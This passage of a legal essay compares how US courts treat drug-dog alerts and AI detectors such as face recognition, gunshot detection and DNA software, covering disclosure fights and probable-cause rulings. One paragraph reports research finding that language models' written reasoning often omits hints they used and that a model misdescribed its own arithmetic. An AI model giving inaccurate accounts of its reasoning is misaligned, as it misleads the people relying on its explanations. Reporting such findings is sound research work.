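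One explanation is that a dog reacts to something coming from this car, while the model estimates how often cars like it contain drugs. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, by the philosophers Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), makes this distinction precise by defining evidence for a claim as sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If someone removes the drugs and airs out the car, a good dog will not alert, but the model will still flag the car because the owner's travel and purchases are the same.

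By this test, face recognition, gunshot detection and weapon detection belong in the same category as the dog when they work properly, because their output depends on the face, the sound or the object. But the test applies to what a detector responds to, whatever its maker calls it. When the tag was there, the horse recogniser's output did not depend on whether there was a horse. Lex alerted to 93 per cent of cars, so the alerts depended little on whether drugs were present. The most useful thing for a court to learn about an opaque detector is therefore whether it would have raised this flag if the target had been absent.

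### Rich and Brennan-Marquez

Law professor Michael Rich wrote about detectors that make predictions in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016). He defines an automated suspicion algorithm as a program that machine learning produces from government data to identify people who are probably involved in crime. Earlier tools supplied facts for an officer or a judge to assess, but these programs decide whether the facts amount to suspicion. Rich argues that a prediction alone should not be enough, since the law requires someone to weigh all the circumstances and the program has only its data. He also doubts that courts can police the accuracy of such systems and looks to safeguards outside the courtroom.

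A dog considers only smell, however, and *Harris* lets its alert suffice unless something else in the case undermines it. A court could treat a prediction the same way. Rich's rule also needs more disclosure than it first appears to, because an officer can only weigh everything together if he knows what went into the prediction. If he adds a suspect's old arrest to the program's output, he may be counting the arrest twice, since the program may have used it already. As for safeguards outside the courtroom, New Jersey's attorney general asked for public comments on police use of face recognition in February 2022 and had taken no action by August 2024, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

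Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *Plausible Cause* asks for more than Rich does. It argues that however accurate the machine is, the police must be able to explain why the facts they observed point to wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. The article closes by arguing that judging depends more on prudence than on intelligence. A judge who sees only a success rate cannot notice, for instance, that a program is flagging people for attending a particular mosque.

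Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, finds merit in this account of probable cause but objects that its argument about machines depends on a hypothetical device, which hides flaws in the reasoning. He wants policy to start from how machines really work. This matters for the systems police use, because their inputs and purpose are usually known even if the calculation is not. "The software compared this still with mugshots and scored this one highest" is about as good an explanation as "the dog is trained to smell heroin and it sat down". Neither explains how the detector reached its result, but a judge can understand both and see what might have gone wrong.

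Explanations can also mislead. Wheetley's account of the two alerts on Harris's truck was plausible, but nobody could check it. A court that requires a plausible explanation may favor an articulate officer over an accurate detector. The case for requiring an explanation is therefore strongest when it could expose a forbidden or irrelevant ground, and weaker when the explanation would substitute for test results.

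### What explanation methods can tell a court

Most attempts to explain an image classifier produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method of this kind to find the tag in the corner of the horse pictures. A heat map can therefore show that a detector relied on the wrong part of the picture, but it is much less informative when the detector relied on the right part. If the map for the Kenwood High School alert had highlighted the crisp packet, the court would still not know whether the software had responded to the shape, the shine or the boy's grip.

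Some maps do not describe what the model has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in neural networks with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced much the same map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that a widely used family of methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model's output will change when its input changes. They also found that running the model again on altered inputs often works better.

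In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

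Police software that writes out its reasons could have the same fault. Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. A lawyer can check such a system's written explanation against the facts, but the explanation is poor evidence of what produced the flag. None of this work examined police detectors, which are mostly smaller and do a single task, so the percentages do not apply to them.

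Running the system again is more useful to a court. An expert with the original image and the same version of the software can blur the background, cover the object, or replace the suspect's photograph with those of men who resemble him. If the system still reports a weapon when the object is covered, the object did not cause the alert. The expert can answer the question about sensitivity directly this way, without a theory of how the network works. However, a crudely edited picture may produce strange results because it is unlike anything the software was trained on. These tests also show only what the flag depended on, not how often such flags are right.

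Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even a full description of a model may not help people judge it, because people judge by intuition and machine learning is valued for finding patterns that intuition misses. They recommend also asking how the model was developed, such as who chose the training pictures, what the developers tested and what problems they found. Somebody wrote down the answers to these questions, and the obstacle to getting them is secrecy.

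### Getting the dog's records

Kit Kinports, a law professor, predicted soon after *Harris* that defendants would often lack the records they needed to contest an alert, because the opinion did not decide whether they were entitled to those records.

Before *Harris*, federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether defendants could obtain a drug dog's records. In *United States v. Gonzalez-Acosta* (1993), the Tenth Circuit let the government withhold a dog's records because the dog was certified at the time of the search. In *United States v. Cedano-Arellano* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant could inspect a drug dog's training and certification records under Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules, which covers government documents "material to preparing the defense". Months after *Harris*, in *United States v. Thomas* (2013), the Ninth Circuit vacated a drug conviction because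 the government had produced only heavily redacted records of a Border Patrol dog.

The Ninth Circuit's approach fits *Harris* better, because the Tenth Circuit relies on the certificate the defendant wants to challenge as the reason for denying him the means to challenge it.

A more technical obstacle is that Rule 16 allows discovery for preparing "the defense", which the Supreme Court in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) interpreted as answering the government's case at trial. A prosecutor can argue that this excludes challenges to a search. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016) and allowed a defendant to seek arrest and search figures from the checkpoint where agents had stopped him. Those figures are similar to a detector's field record, and the same reasoning would cover a log of its flags.

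A disclosure rule can't produce records that nobody made, such as a list of Wheetley's fruitless searches. A possible response is to count thin or missing records against the government, as the judge did in the Iowa case about the dog Duke. If such records never weaken the prosecution's case, a police department has little reason to keep better ones.

### Source code in State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They caught the men within a few blocks and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route one of them, Corey Pickett, had taken. The DNA on the revolver was too sparse or mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much more probable the data are if a given person contributed to the sample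 than if an unrelated person did. The results linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the state's expert witness, replied that the code had about 170,000 lines and would take one person about eight and a half years to read. He offered a supervised, video-recorded inspection. The defence expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to accept liability for a breach, including an automatic $1,000,000 fine.

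The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) rejected both the secrecy and the terms. The state could protect the company with an order forbidding the defence to pass the code on, as courts do in commercial cases. A defendant has to show a "particularized need", and the judge considers four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
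- how specific it is;
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
- anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met this test. The company cited more than thirty validation studies, but the New Jersey Appellate Division noted that Perlin had omitted his own or his company's part in them. The court also noted that nobody outside the company had examined whether the code did what the published method required. According to Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief, the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies.

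The court relied heavily on earlier reviews of other programs. It wrote that a review had shown New York City's DNA software to be unreliable, and that analysts had found errors in a rival product, STRmix, after a court forced its maker to reveal the code. The prosecutors disputed this history in their motion for reconsideration, which Cybergenetics published in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). They argued that testing rather than code review had uncovered the faults. STRmix (2021) also said that briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its product. In a 2025 brief in another murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, the State of New Jersey argued that the sheer volume of "ground truth testing" of STRmix, meaning tests on samples whose contributors the testers know, was proof enough.

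The prosecutors have a good point about what finds most errors, but testing has a particular weakness with this kind of software. A tester knows whether a person's DNA is in a sample, but not whether the right figure for the strength of the match is a thousand or a million. A coding error could inflate that figure, which a jury may hear, without the software ever identifying the wrong person in a test. Code review is one of the few ways to find such an error, and it need not lead a court to exclude the evidence. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a review of a breath-test device in *State v. Chun* (2008), the review found faults, and the court allowed the device's results under conditions.

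Source code is less useful for examining face recognition than for examining TrueAllele. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's method line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from millions of learned values that no one can read as instructions. The source code describes how the network is laid out and trained, and might reveal a bug in how the software prepares images, but an expert would usually learn more by running the program on photographs he chose himself. A company can also allow this without showing him how its software works. Perlin offered such access for TrueAllele, but it would be a better substitute for source code in a face search.

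### Thirteen items in State v. Arteaga

The day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and struck an employee with his pistol. State investigators ran a face search on an image from the shop's camera, found no match, and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it and returned a photograph of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee picked Arteaga from a set of six photographs. So did the shop's manager, who had not been present at the robbery but thought she had seen the man earlier.

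Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the name and version of the software, its source code, its error rates, every edited copy of the still, the full candidate list with scores, details of the database, and the analyst's notes and training. The state supplied the matched photographs and the top ten candidates for each image. Some images had two separate sets of results, so the analyst had apparently used more than one database or program. The defence did not know which.

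The trial judge refused the rest. In her view the software had only produced a photograph that resembled the robber, and the witnesses had supplied probable cause. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). It reasoned that if the search was wrong, the photo array did not contain the robber and the witnesses could not have chosen correctly. A "lead" can therefore shape the evidence that is supposed to confirm it. Argueta and colleagues' lineup experiment supports the court's reasoning, since students chose an innocent lookalike more often when the software had drawn him from a larger database.

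The judges also rejected the state's suggestion that Arteaga should subpoena New York himself. The New York police had run the search for the prosecution and so belonged to the prosecution team, which must disclose evidence favourable to the accused under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The ruling does not clearly extend to a vendor. The judges discussed an earlier case about a breath-test machine, in which the same court, the New Jersey Appellate Division, had left the defendant to subpoena repair records from the private company that held them. The prosecution may likewise have no duty to disclose a vendor's unpublished tests.

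One of the thirteen items shows how the two kinds of opacity can be confused. The defence wanted a list of the facial measurements, or "nodal points", that the software used and the weight it gave to each. The court's description of the technology, which cites a 2013 article, suggests that such a list exists. Modern neural networks generally have no such list, so a vendor that says it has nothing to produce may be telling the truth.

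Arteaga never received the material. New Jersey Monitor reports that prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

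### The current rule in New Jersey

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling. Police investigating a fatal shooting showed an informant footage from a nearby street. The informant named one man as "Fat Daddy" and gave his Instagram account. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search, which returned Tybear Miles among others, and the informant then recognised Miles's mugshot. No witness identified Miles as the gunman. The trial judge ordered the state to produce all thirteen items from Arteaga's case.

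Justice Douglas Fasciale, who had written *Pickett* as an appeal judge, held for a unanimous court that disclosure could not follow a "rigid thirteen-item checklist". The wording recalls Kagan's objection to the Florida court's list. Instead of the checklist, Fasciale required the state to identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, provide publicly available error rates, and show how the police used the software, including the original image, any edits and the matches. The court wrote that in most cases this will be the minimum for a fair trial. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the duty as covering any use of the technology in a criminal case, which is slightly broader than the opinion's wording.

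Disclosure of source code and other proprietary material now requires the *Pickett* steps, in which the state must show good cause for secrecy and the defendant must then show a particularized need. Miles's lawyer had told the justices that he did not know whether the code would help him. Giving him the basic facts first is better than making him guess what else to ask for. The line between basic facts and proprietary material could still leave out something important, because a vendor may call its unpublished error rates proprietary, and those may be the only rates measured on images like the ones in the case.

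The search results in Miles's case show how much the basic facts can reveal. The state produced two lists of ten candidates. Miles was eighth on one. The opinion first says the top five places on the other were five images of Miles, but later says they were five other people. If the first description is right and both searches began with the same picture, one system ranked seven other people above him, while the other filled its top five places with images of him. An expert would want to know which program produced which list, but no one could say. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any request in the case.

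The New Jersey Supreme Court let the trial judge decide what should happen if the state cannot produce the material it is required to disclose. Barring the police from mentioning the search would be a weak remedy, because the prosecution did not plan to mention it. Excluding the informant's identification of the mugshot, which resulted from the search, would take evidence away from the state. A deadline would also help, since Arteaga won his appeal about three and a half years after his arrest.

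## Weighing the evidence: how courts have ruled on dogs and on AI systems

At the hearing Kagan described, a judge weighs the evidence from both sides. The best figures on how often defendants win these hearings concern dogs. A legal scholar read every federal district court decision on the Westlaw database, up to May 2020, that cited *Harris* and contained the word "dog". In 141 of the 278 decisions, the parties disputed probable cause and the judge applied *Harris* to decide it. The judges found the dog's alert insufficient in 12 of those 141, or 8.5 per cent.

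In nine of the twelve, the judge relied at least partly on weaknesses in the dog's training or certification, or in the proof of either. *Keeling* and *Diaz* were two of these. In *United States v. Stokes*, the government offered no evidence of the dog's reliability. In *United States v. González-Seda*, the government said nothing at the hearing about the dog's record, and the district court held that the magistrate judge had wrongly required the defendant to prove the dog unreliable. *United States v. Summers* concerned a dog that could supposedly smell people hidden in cars. The government could not explain how the dog had learned to distinguish hidden passengers from ordinary ones, and the handler testified that he did not understand it either.

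A successful challenge to the alert did not always invalidate the search. In *Keeling*, *Stokes* and *González-Seda*, the police had probable cause without the dog. So at most nine of the 141 disputes could have ended with a court excluding evidence because of an inadequate alert.

### Presumption or fixed rule

Kit Kinports predicted in 2013 that *Harris* would work in practice as a fixed rule, under which a trained dog's alert always provides probable cause. A defendant lacks the dog's records and, without having watched the sniff, cannot know whether the handler cued the dog. Crespo later wrote that the decision already had this effect. The scholar who counted the cases disagrees, and argues that judges in the twelve rulings applied a presumption that defendants can actually rebut. Dashboard and body camera video also addresses part of Kinports's worry, since judges in several of the twelve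 cases could watch the sniff themselves.

The twelve cases are weaker evidence against Kinports than they look. Even under a fixed rule, the government would have to prove that the dog was trained and that it alerted. The government offered no proof of reliability in *Stokes* and *González-Seda*. In *Peterson* the dog never gave its trained signal, and in *Wilson* the judge did not believe the dog had alerted. So all four could have come out the same way under the rule Kinports predicted. That leaves at most eight cases in 141, about 6 per cent, in which a judge heard evidence of a trained dog's alert and still found it insufficient. *Acosta*, where gaps in the records rebutted the presumption, is the clearest of them.

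The other 129 cases are harder to interpret. The alerts should have survived if most of those dogs were reliable, but they would also have survived if the dogs were unreliable and the defendants had no records to prove it. Kinports's prediction was about missing information, and in a written opinion a defendant who lacks information looks the same as one who has no case. A better test would compare courts that order the government to hand over a dog's records with courts that do not. If defendants won much more often where they saw the records, some of the losses elsewhere would be due to secrecy.

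Published decisions also leave out many cases. A judge who rules from the bench may never write an opinion, and a prosecutor who expects to lose can offer a plea bargain or drop the charge. The count excludes state courts, where most drug prosecutions take place. It also excludes searches that found nothing illegal, since they leave no evidence to suppress. The 8.5 per cent figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often defendants defeated the alert in written federal rulings, but not of how often dogs are unreliable.

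Some courts have come close to Kinports's fixed rule. Under a Sixth Circuit precedent, also called *United States v. Diaz*, an officer's testimony about a dog's training can establish its reliability without the records, even if he cannot give exact error rates. A federal court in New Mexico refused a defendant the detailed training records because he already had the certification dates and overall scores and could cross-examine the handler. In *United States v. White*, a federal court in Maine refused access to field records, citing Kagan's rejection of a mandatory checklist. That misreads *Harris*, which left open whether the state may keep an existing record from the defence. Other federal courts have since ordered the government to produce such records. A defendant therefore has the legal right to rebut the presumption everywhere, but how far he can use it depends on where the police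 stopped him.

### One car in Peoria

Courts have had fewer chances to rule on AI systems than on dogs, and the cases on gunshot detectors mostly concern brief stops, which need only reasonable suspicion. At 4.40 a.m. on 29 July 2018, ShotSpotter reported two shots near the dead end of North Ellis Street in Peoria, Illinois, and then three more. The police dispatcher also reported cars leaving and a man running away. Just over five minutes after the first alert, Officer Travis Ellefritz blocked the only car he could see on the street. The men inside pointed behind them and shouted that "they" were down there, and Ellefritz saw a crowd of 15 to 20 people at the dead end. One of the men in the car, Terrill Rickmon, had a bullet wound in his leg and a handgun under his seat. His criminal record barred him from having a gun, and he received 75 months in prison.

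In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), Judge Flaum wrote for a divided federal appeals court that the stop was lawful. He compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and found that 911 calls had corroborated its alert. He also relied on the danger of gunfire, the short time and distance between the shots and the stop, the empty street, and Officer Ellefritz's experience of shootings on that block. But he doubted that a single ShotSpotter alert would be enough by itself to justify a stop.

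Flaum cited *Harris* in two footnotes, both times against the defendant. In one, he used Kagan's objection to rigid rules to reject Rickmon's argument that an officer needs a description of the suspect or the car. In the other, he noted that a defendant can challenge reliability through cross-examination and that Rickmon, like Harris, had not pressed the point. But Rickmon had raised it at the start, complaining in a motion he wrote himself that Peoria's police had no records of how many ShotSpotter reports were false. Although the evidence did not show how often the city received incorrect reports, Flaum left the question of the system's reliability for a future case in which one alert is the only fact supporting a stop.

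Treating an untested system like an anonymous tip gives it a sensible weight, but the reason courts distrust such tips does not quite fit. They distrust anonymous callers partly because nobody can hold them to account for lying. Lying is not a concern with a microphone, but the software and the employee who listens to the recording can mistake a firework for a gun, and testers could measure how often they do. Once testers had measured this, a court would have no more reason to treat the system like an anonymous caller than to treat a certified dog like one.

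The dissenting judge would have suppressed the gun. Ellefritz had admitted that he would have stopped any car he saw on North Ellis Street, so in the dissent's words the only thing that distinguished this one "was that it existed". The shooter might have gone into a house or run across the grass to a car park. Nobody had suggested that Rickmon fired a shot, and his wound made him look like a victim. The wound cannot count against the stop, since Ellefritz learned of it afterwards. The dissent's stronger point is that the alert gave Ellefritz a good reason to go to the street but little reason to single out anyone there.

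### A concession in Milwaukee

The defendant in *Rickmon* dropped the question of reliability, and the defendant in the leading Wisconsin case, Avan Nimmer, conceded it. At about 10 p.m. one night in summer 2019, two Milwaukee officers received a ShotSpotter report of four shots about three blocks away. They arrived within a minute and saw one person, Nimmer. He doubled his walking pace, felt around his left side with his left hand, and turned that side away from the officer who approached him. The officer frisked him and found a pistol, which his criminal record barred him from having.

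An intermediate court reversed the trial judge's decision to admit the gun. It said that being near a suspected crime is not enough, and wondered whether police had learned to use "magic" words to describe ordinary movements. In *State v. Nimmer*, Justice Rebecca Grassl Bradley (2022) restored the trial judge's result, and no justice dissented. She held that the intermediate court should have weighed the facts together instead of discounting them one at a time. However, the justices rejected the trial judge's remark that police should investigate anyone within a couple of blocks a minute or two after an alert.

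Bradley began her opinion by calling the reports "concededly reliable". At oral argument, Nimmer's lawyer had told the justices that he was not challenging ShotSpotter and that he thought it could now tell gunfire from firecrackers. The other evidence was one officer's testimony that he had responded to more than a thousand reports and found the system "pretty accurate". The Chicago inspector general's figures on how seldom officers confirmed an alert would have been useful for questioning the officer, but they were published ten months before the ruling, long after Nimmer's suppression hearing. An appeal court normally works from the evidence the trial judge heard.

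### Linking a person to a sound

Judges' longest argument about what a gunshot alert proves came in a Pennsylvania case. At about 2 a.m. on 17 September 2019, ShotSpotter reported one shot near 1439 Hoffman Street in Pittsburgh and then four more. Officer Nathan Powers was a block or two away and testified that he arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert. He saw a parked car with its headlights on, Jamar Foster in the driver's seat and Tiffany Towns beside him. As Powers approached, Foster walked towards a house and Towns moved around in the car, trying to grab things such as her purse. Foster kept walking after Powers ordered him back to the street, and officers drew their guns and handcuffed him on the ground.

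Nobody prosecuted Foster for the shooting. He had a blood alcohol level of 0.2 per cent and a suspended licence, and he was convicted of drunk driving. The stop had to be lawful for that evidence to be admissible.

Justice Dougherty (2026), in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, upheld it for five of the seven members of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court on 19 May 2026. He relied on these facts together and accepted that none might be enough alone:

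- two alerts, late at night, for gunfire in a residential neighbourhood;
- the speed of the police response, which left the shooter little time to hide or flee;
- the absence of anyone except Foster and Towns at the scene;
- Towns's movements and Foster's walking away when the police arrived.

Dougherty rejected one factor the lower court had used, the state's claim that the place was a high-crime area, because Powers had testified only that it had been a "hot spot" in the past. Foster wanted the alert treated as an anonymous tip, which needs corroboration. Dougherty refused because he thought the comparison complicated a simple question about all the circumstances.

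The state had argued that the system, unlike a tip, involves no person who could lie. But Dougherty's opening paragraph describes people listening to each sound and deciding whether it is gunfire.

Justice Donohue (2026), dissenting in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, noted that nobody had offered evidence at the suppression hearing about how reliably ShotSpotter detects gunshots. She therefore assumed that both alerts were correct and asked what connected Foster to the sound. She wrote that a person found alone in a field just after a shot probably fired it, while someone in a concert crowd probably did not. The link weakens with time and distance, and she thought the majority had exaggerated both.

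Powers arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the alert, but he had testified that ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to decide whether a sound is gunfire. He therefore arrived at least 40 to 60 seconds after the last shot, which was long enough for a gunman to leave and for an innocent couple to drive up and park. Powers put the system's accuracy at 80 to 100 feet. When the defence asked whether somebody could have fired on the next block, he referred the lawyer to a technician. He had seen nobody else on Hoffman Street but gave no evidence about the neighbouring streets.

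Donohue also found nothing evasive in what Foster did before the order to stop. She read the testimony to mean that he was already walking away when Powers switched on his emergency lights. Dougherty read the same testimony the other way, because an appeal court resolves conflicts in favour of the side that won at the hearing. Donohue thought Towns was reaching for her purse before getting out of the car.

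Both justices relied on common sense to judge whether the shooter was still there when police arrived. Dougherty thought a quick arrival made it more likely, while Donohue thought that criminals rarely linger after firing on a public street. If the shooter is still there half the time when an officer arrives within a minute, and two people are in sight, the chance that a particular one of them fired is about one in four. If the shooter stays only one time in ten, the chance is one in twenty. Police could learn which figure is closer by keeping a log of what the first officers on the scene find.

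The majority's position is easier to defend at one in four, since reasonable suspicion, as Dougherty noted, "falls considerably short" of 51 per cent. But both opinions took it as certain that the sound was gunfire, as judges must when nobody disputes it. New York's field record supports only a range of 13 to 95 per cent for the chance that an alert of this kind is gunfire. Multiplying one in four by that range gives about 3 to 24 per cent. This rough calculation ignores Foster's walking away and Towns's movements, which raise the figure if they were suspicious at all.

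The Pittsburgh alerts were almost certainly right. According to the criminal complaint, police found three spent casings beside the car, and Towns said her gun had gone off by accident. Foster himself testified that he had heard the shots. Neither side had put the complaint into evidence at the suppression hearing, so the justices did not count it.

### What the state had to prove

| Case | Time from alert to police arrival | Other evidence | What happened on reliability |
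|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickmon* | Up to about five minutes | Caller's report of cars leaving, only car on the street | Defendant dropped the issue, court left it open |
| *Nimmer* | A minute or less | Only person there, quickened pace, hidden left side | Defence conceded it |
| *Foster* | 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert | Only two people there, movements towards purse and house | No evidence offered, court assumed the alerts were right |

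The table shows that a gunshot system oddly received more trust than a dog. In *González-Seda*, the government proved nothing about the dog, and a judge gave its alert no weight. In *Foster*, the state proved nothing about detection either, but the alert was the most important fact in the case.

This is partly excusable because a brief stop needs less suspicion than the car search in a dog case, and because an appeal court cannot blame the state for failing to answer an objection the defendant never made. But neither reason explains why the state should not have to offer some proof at the start. If lawyers routinely asked for that proof, SoundThinking would have to send a witness who could explain the 97 per cent figure.

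### A face search in a Cleveland murder case

*State v. Tolbert* raises a different problem, because the police told the judge about an identification without mentioning the software behind it. On 14 February 2024, cameras in Cleveland recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice in the back. Detectives traced the gunman to the area of an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, on a live camera, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave that area and go into a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Fusion Center, a regional police intelligence office, which ran them through Clearview AI's face recognition software and got Qeyeon Tolbert as a lead.

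Detective Michael Legg then asked for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment. He wrote in his affidavit that, through the Fusion Center, police had "received an identification" of the man and learned that he was on parole at that address. He did not mention face recognition or the report's disclaimer, which warned investigators to treat results as leads and verify them independently, and forbade using them in any court filing. A judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and Tolbert faces charges that include aggravated murder.

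Even a perfect match from the face search could show only that the man in the shop was Tolbert. The claim that he was also the gunman rested on detectives' impression of his build, clothes and walk, a week after a killing they had seen only on video.

In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed everything the police had found. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said the issuing judge would have seen a "red flag" if told the information was "admittedly unreliable". The prosecutor appealed five days after the hearing, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, and won a reversal on 25 September 2025.

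Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, reversed because the trial judge had skipped two legal tests, and expressed no view on whether the software was accurate. The first test, from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), requires the defendant to prove that the officer made a false statement or misleading omission, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then sets the false material aside and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still provides probable cause. The second test comes from *State v. Castagnola* (2015), an Ohio case in which a detective inferred that a suspect had looked up an address on his computer and presented the inference as fact. Under that test, an officer may draw routine inferences but must disclose any inference that is important to probable cause and takes complicated reasoning to reach. Calabrese sent the case back for findings on both tests.

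Turning a software lead into "an identification" seems a good example of what *Castagnola* forbids. The identification was directly relevant because it attached a name and an apartment number to the suspect, and the reasoning behind it was complicated. Detectives testified that they had compared the shop's images with other pictures of Tolbert, which gives the state a response, but the comparison added little because the software had chosen Tolbert for his resemblance to the person in those images.

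The *Franks* test is a closer question. Without the disputed paragraph, the affidavit still contained video of the gunman running towards 403 East 152nd Street and of a similar man later using its front entrance. That might justify searching the building. The justification for searching Apartment 1 is less clear, because the police report showing that the entrance opened directly into that apartment is dated the day after the warrant. Tolbert also argued that video from the night of the shooting showed the suspect going in and out of number 363.

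The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in April in support of Tolbert, quotes the hearing transcript as saying that the search returned "multiple photos of multiple people". If so, Legg or someone else had to choose Tolbert from them, and the issuing judge did not know about the others. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported in June that the second appeal was still undecided.

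### An arrest on a match alone

A Kentucky case bears more directly on what a face match is worth by itself. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's account of the lawsuit, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Osorio alleges that the two men looked very different and that Kilmer settled on him without checking further. Police jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

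Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal trial judge, let the case proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

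At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer did nothing to check the match. If Kilmer can show that he checked it, he may still win. Even so, the legal rule is stricter than the one for dogs, because under *Harris* a certified dog's alert needs no corroboration if the defendant does not challenge the dog's reliability.

The two results in Osorio's case illustrate the reason for a stricter rule. If one of the two men was certainly the man at the bank, and nothing favoured either, Osorio had an even chance of being him. That is higher than the one in three in *Pringle*, where the Supreme Court upheld the arrest, so a court that looked only at percentages might have accepted Osorio's arrest too. But the man at the bank may not have been in any of the software's photographs, and Kilmer could not tell from the output whether he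 was. Phoning to ask where Osorio had been on 30 August might have helped him find out.

Kilmer, not the software, concluded that Osorio had committed a crime, so Meredith's rule works better as a limit on what an officer may infer from a match than as a judgment about the software.

### Two lawsuits without a ruling

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that police used a wrong face match to obtain a warrant for his arrest over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the opposite coast. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announced the suit on 10 June 2026, against the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices. As with Tolbert's affidavit, the argument concerns what the issuing judge was not told. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists facts that the officer allegedly knew and left out:

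- the poor quality of the image he had searched with;
- a search of licence-plate readers, which suggested that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident;
- the difficulty of being a "regular" at a restaurant so far from home;
- Dillon's firm denial;
- physical features that differed from the suspect's.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the licence-plate search is the most damaging, because the police had independently checked the match, the result counted against it, and the judge never saw that result. A judge reviewing a warrant application cannot catch such an error unless officers report the checks that count against a match as well as those that support it.

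The other suit, in federal court in Nevada, concerns Killinger, whom a Reno police officer, Jager, arrested after a face match. According to the amended complaint, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified under oath on 22 January 2026. He took full responsibility, accepted that such an arrest needed corroboration and said there had been none. The case was still pending in April 2026. If the account is accurate, the admission helps Killinger but makes a ruling on the software less likely, because a judge can find the arrest unlawful without considering how often the software is wrong. His lawyers also allege systemic misuse, which would require evidence about more than one arrest.

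### Why few rulings reach accuracy

The rulings so far deal much more with police conduct than with detectors, partly because of ordinary legal tactics. The defence may lack the expert and records needed to challenge a detector properly, but it needs neither to argue that the alert did not point to the defendant. Nimmer's lawyer made that argument and conceded the software's reliability, perhaps as an easy way to keep the justices' attention on it. An objection that a lawyer fails to make at the hearing is usually lost, as Harris's own case showed. The next defendant then faces an appeal court decision that treats the alert as accurate, although nobody argued about its accuracy.

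When a lawyer does object, the judge often has other facts to rely on. Under the totality-of-the-circumstances test, a court can uphold a stop without deciding how much the alert contributed, and judges generally avoid deciding more than a case requires. This is sound practice in any one case, but it leaves the same question unanswered over many cases because police seldom stop somebody on an alert alone, or seldom admit to it.

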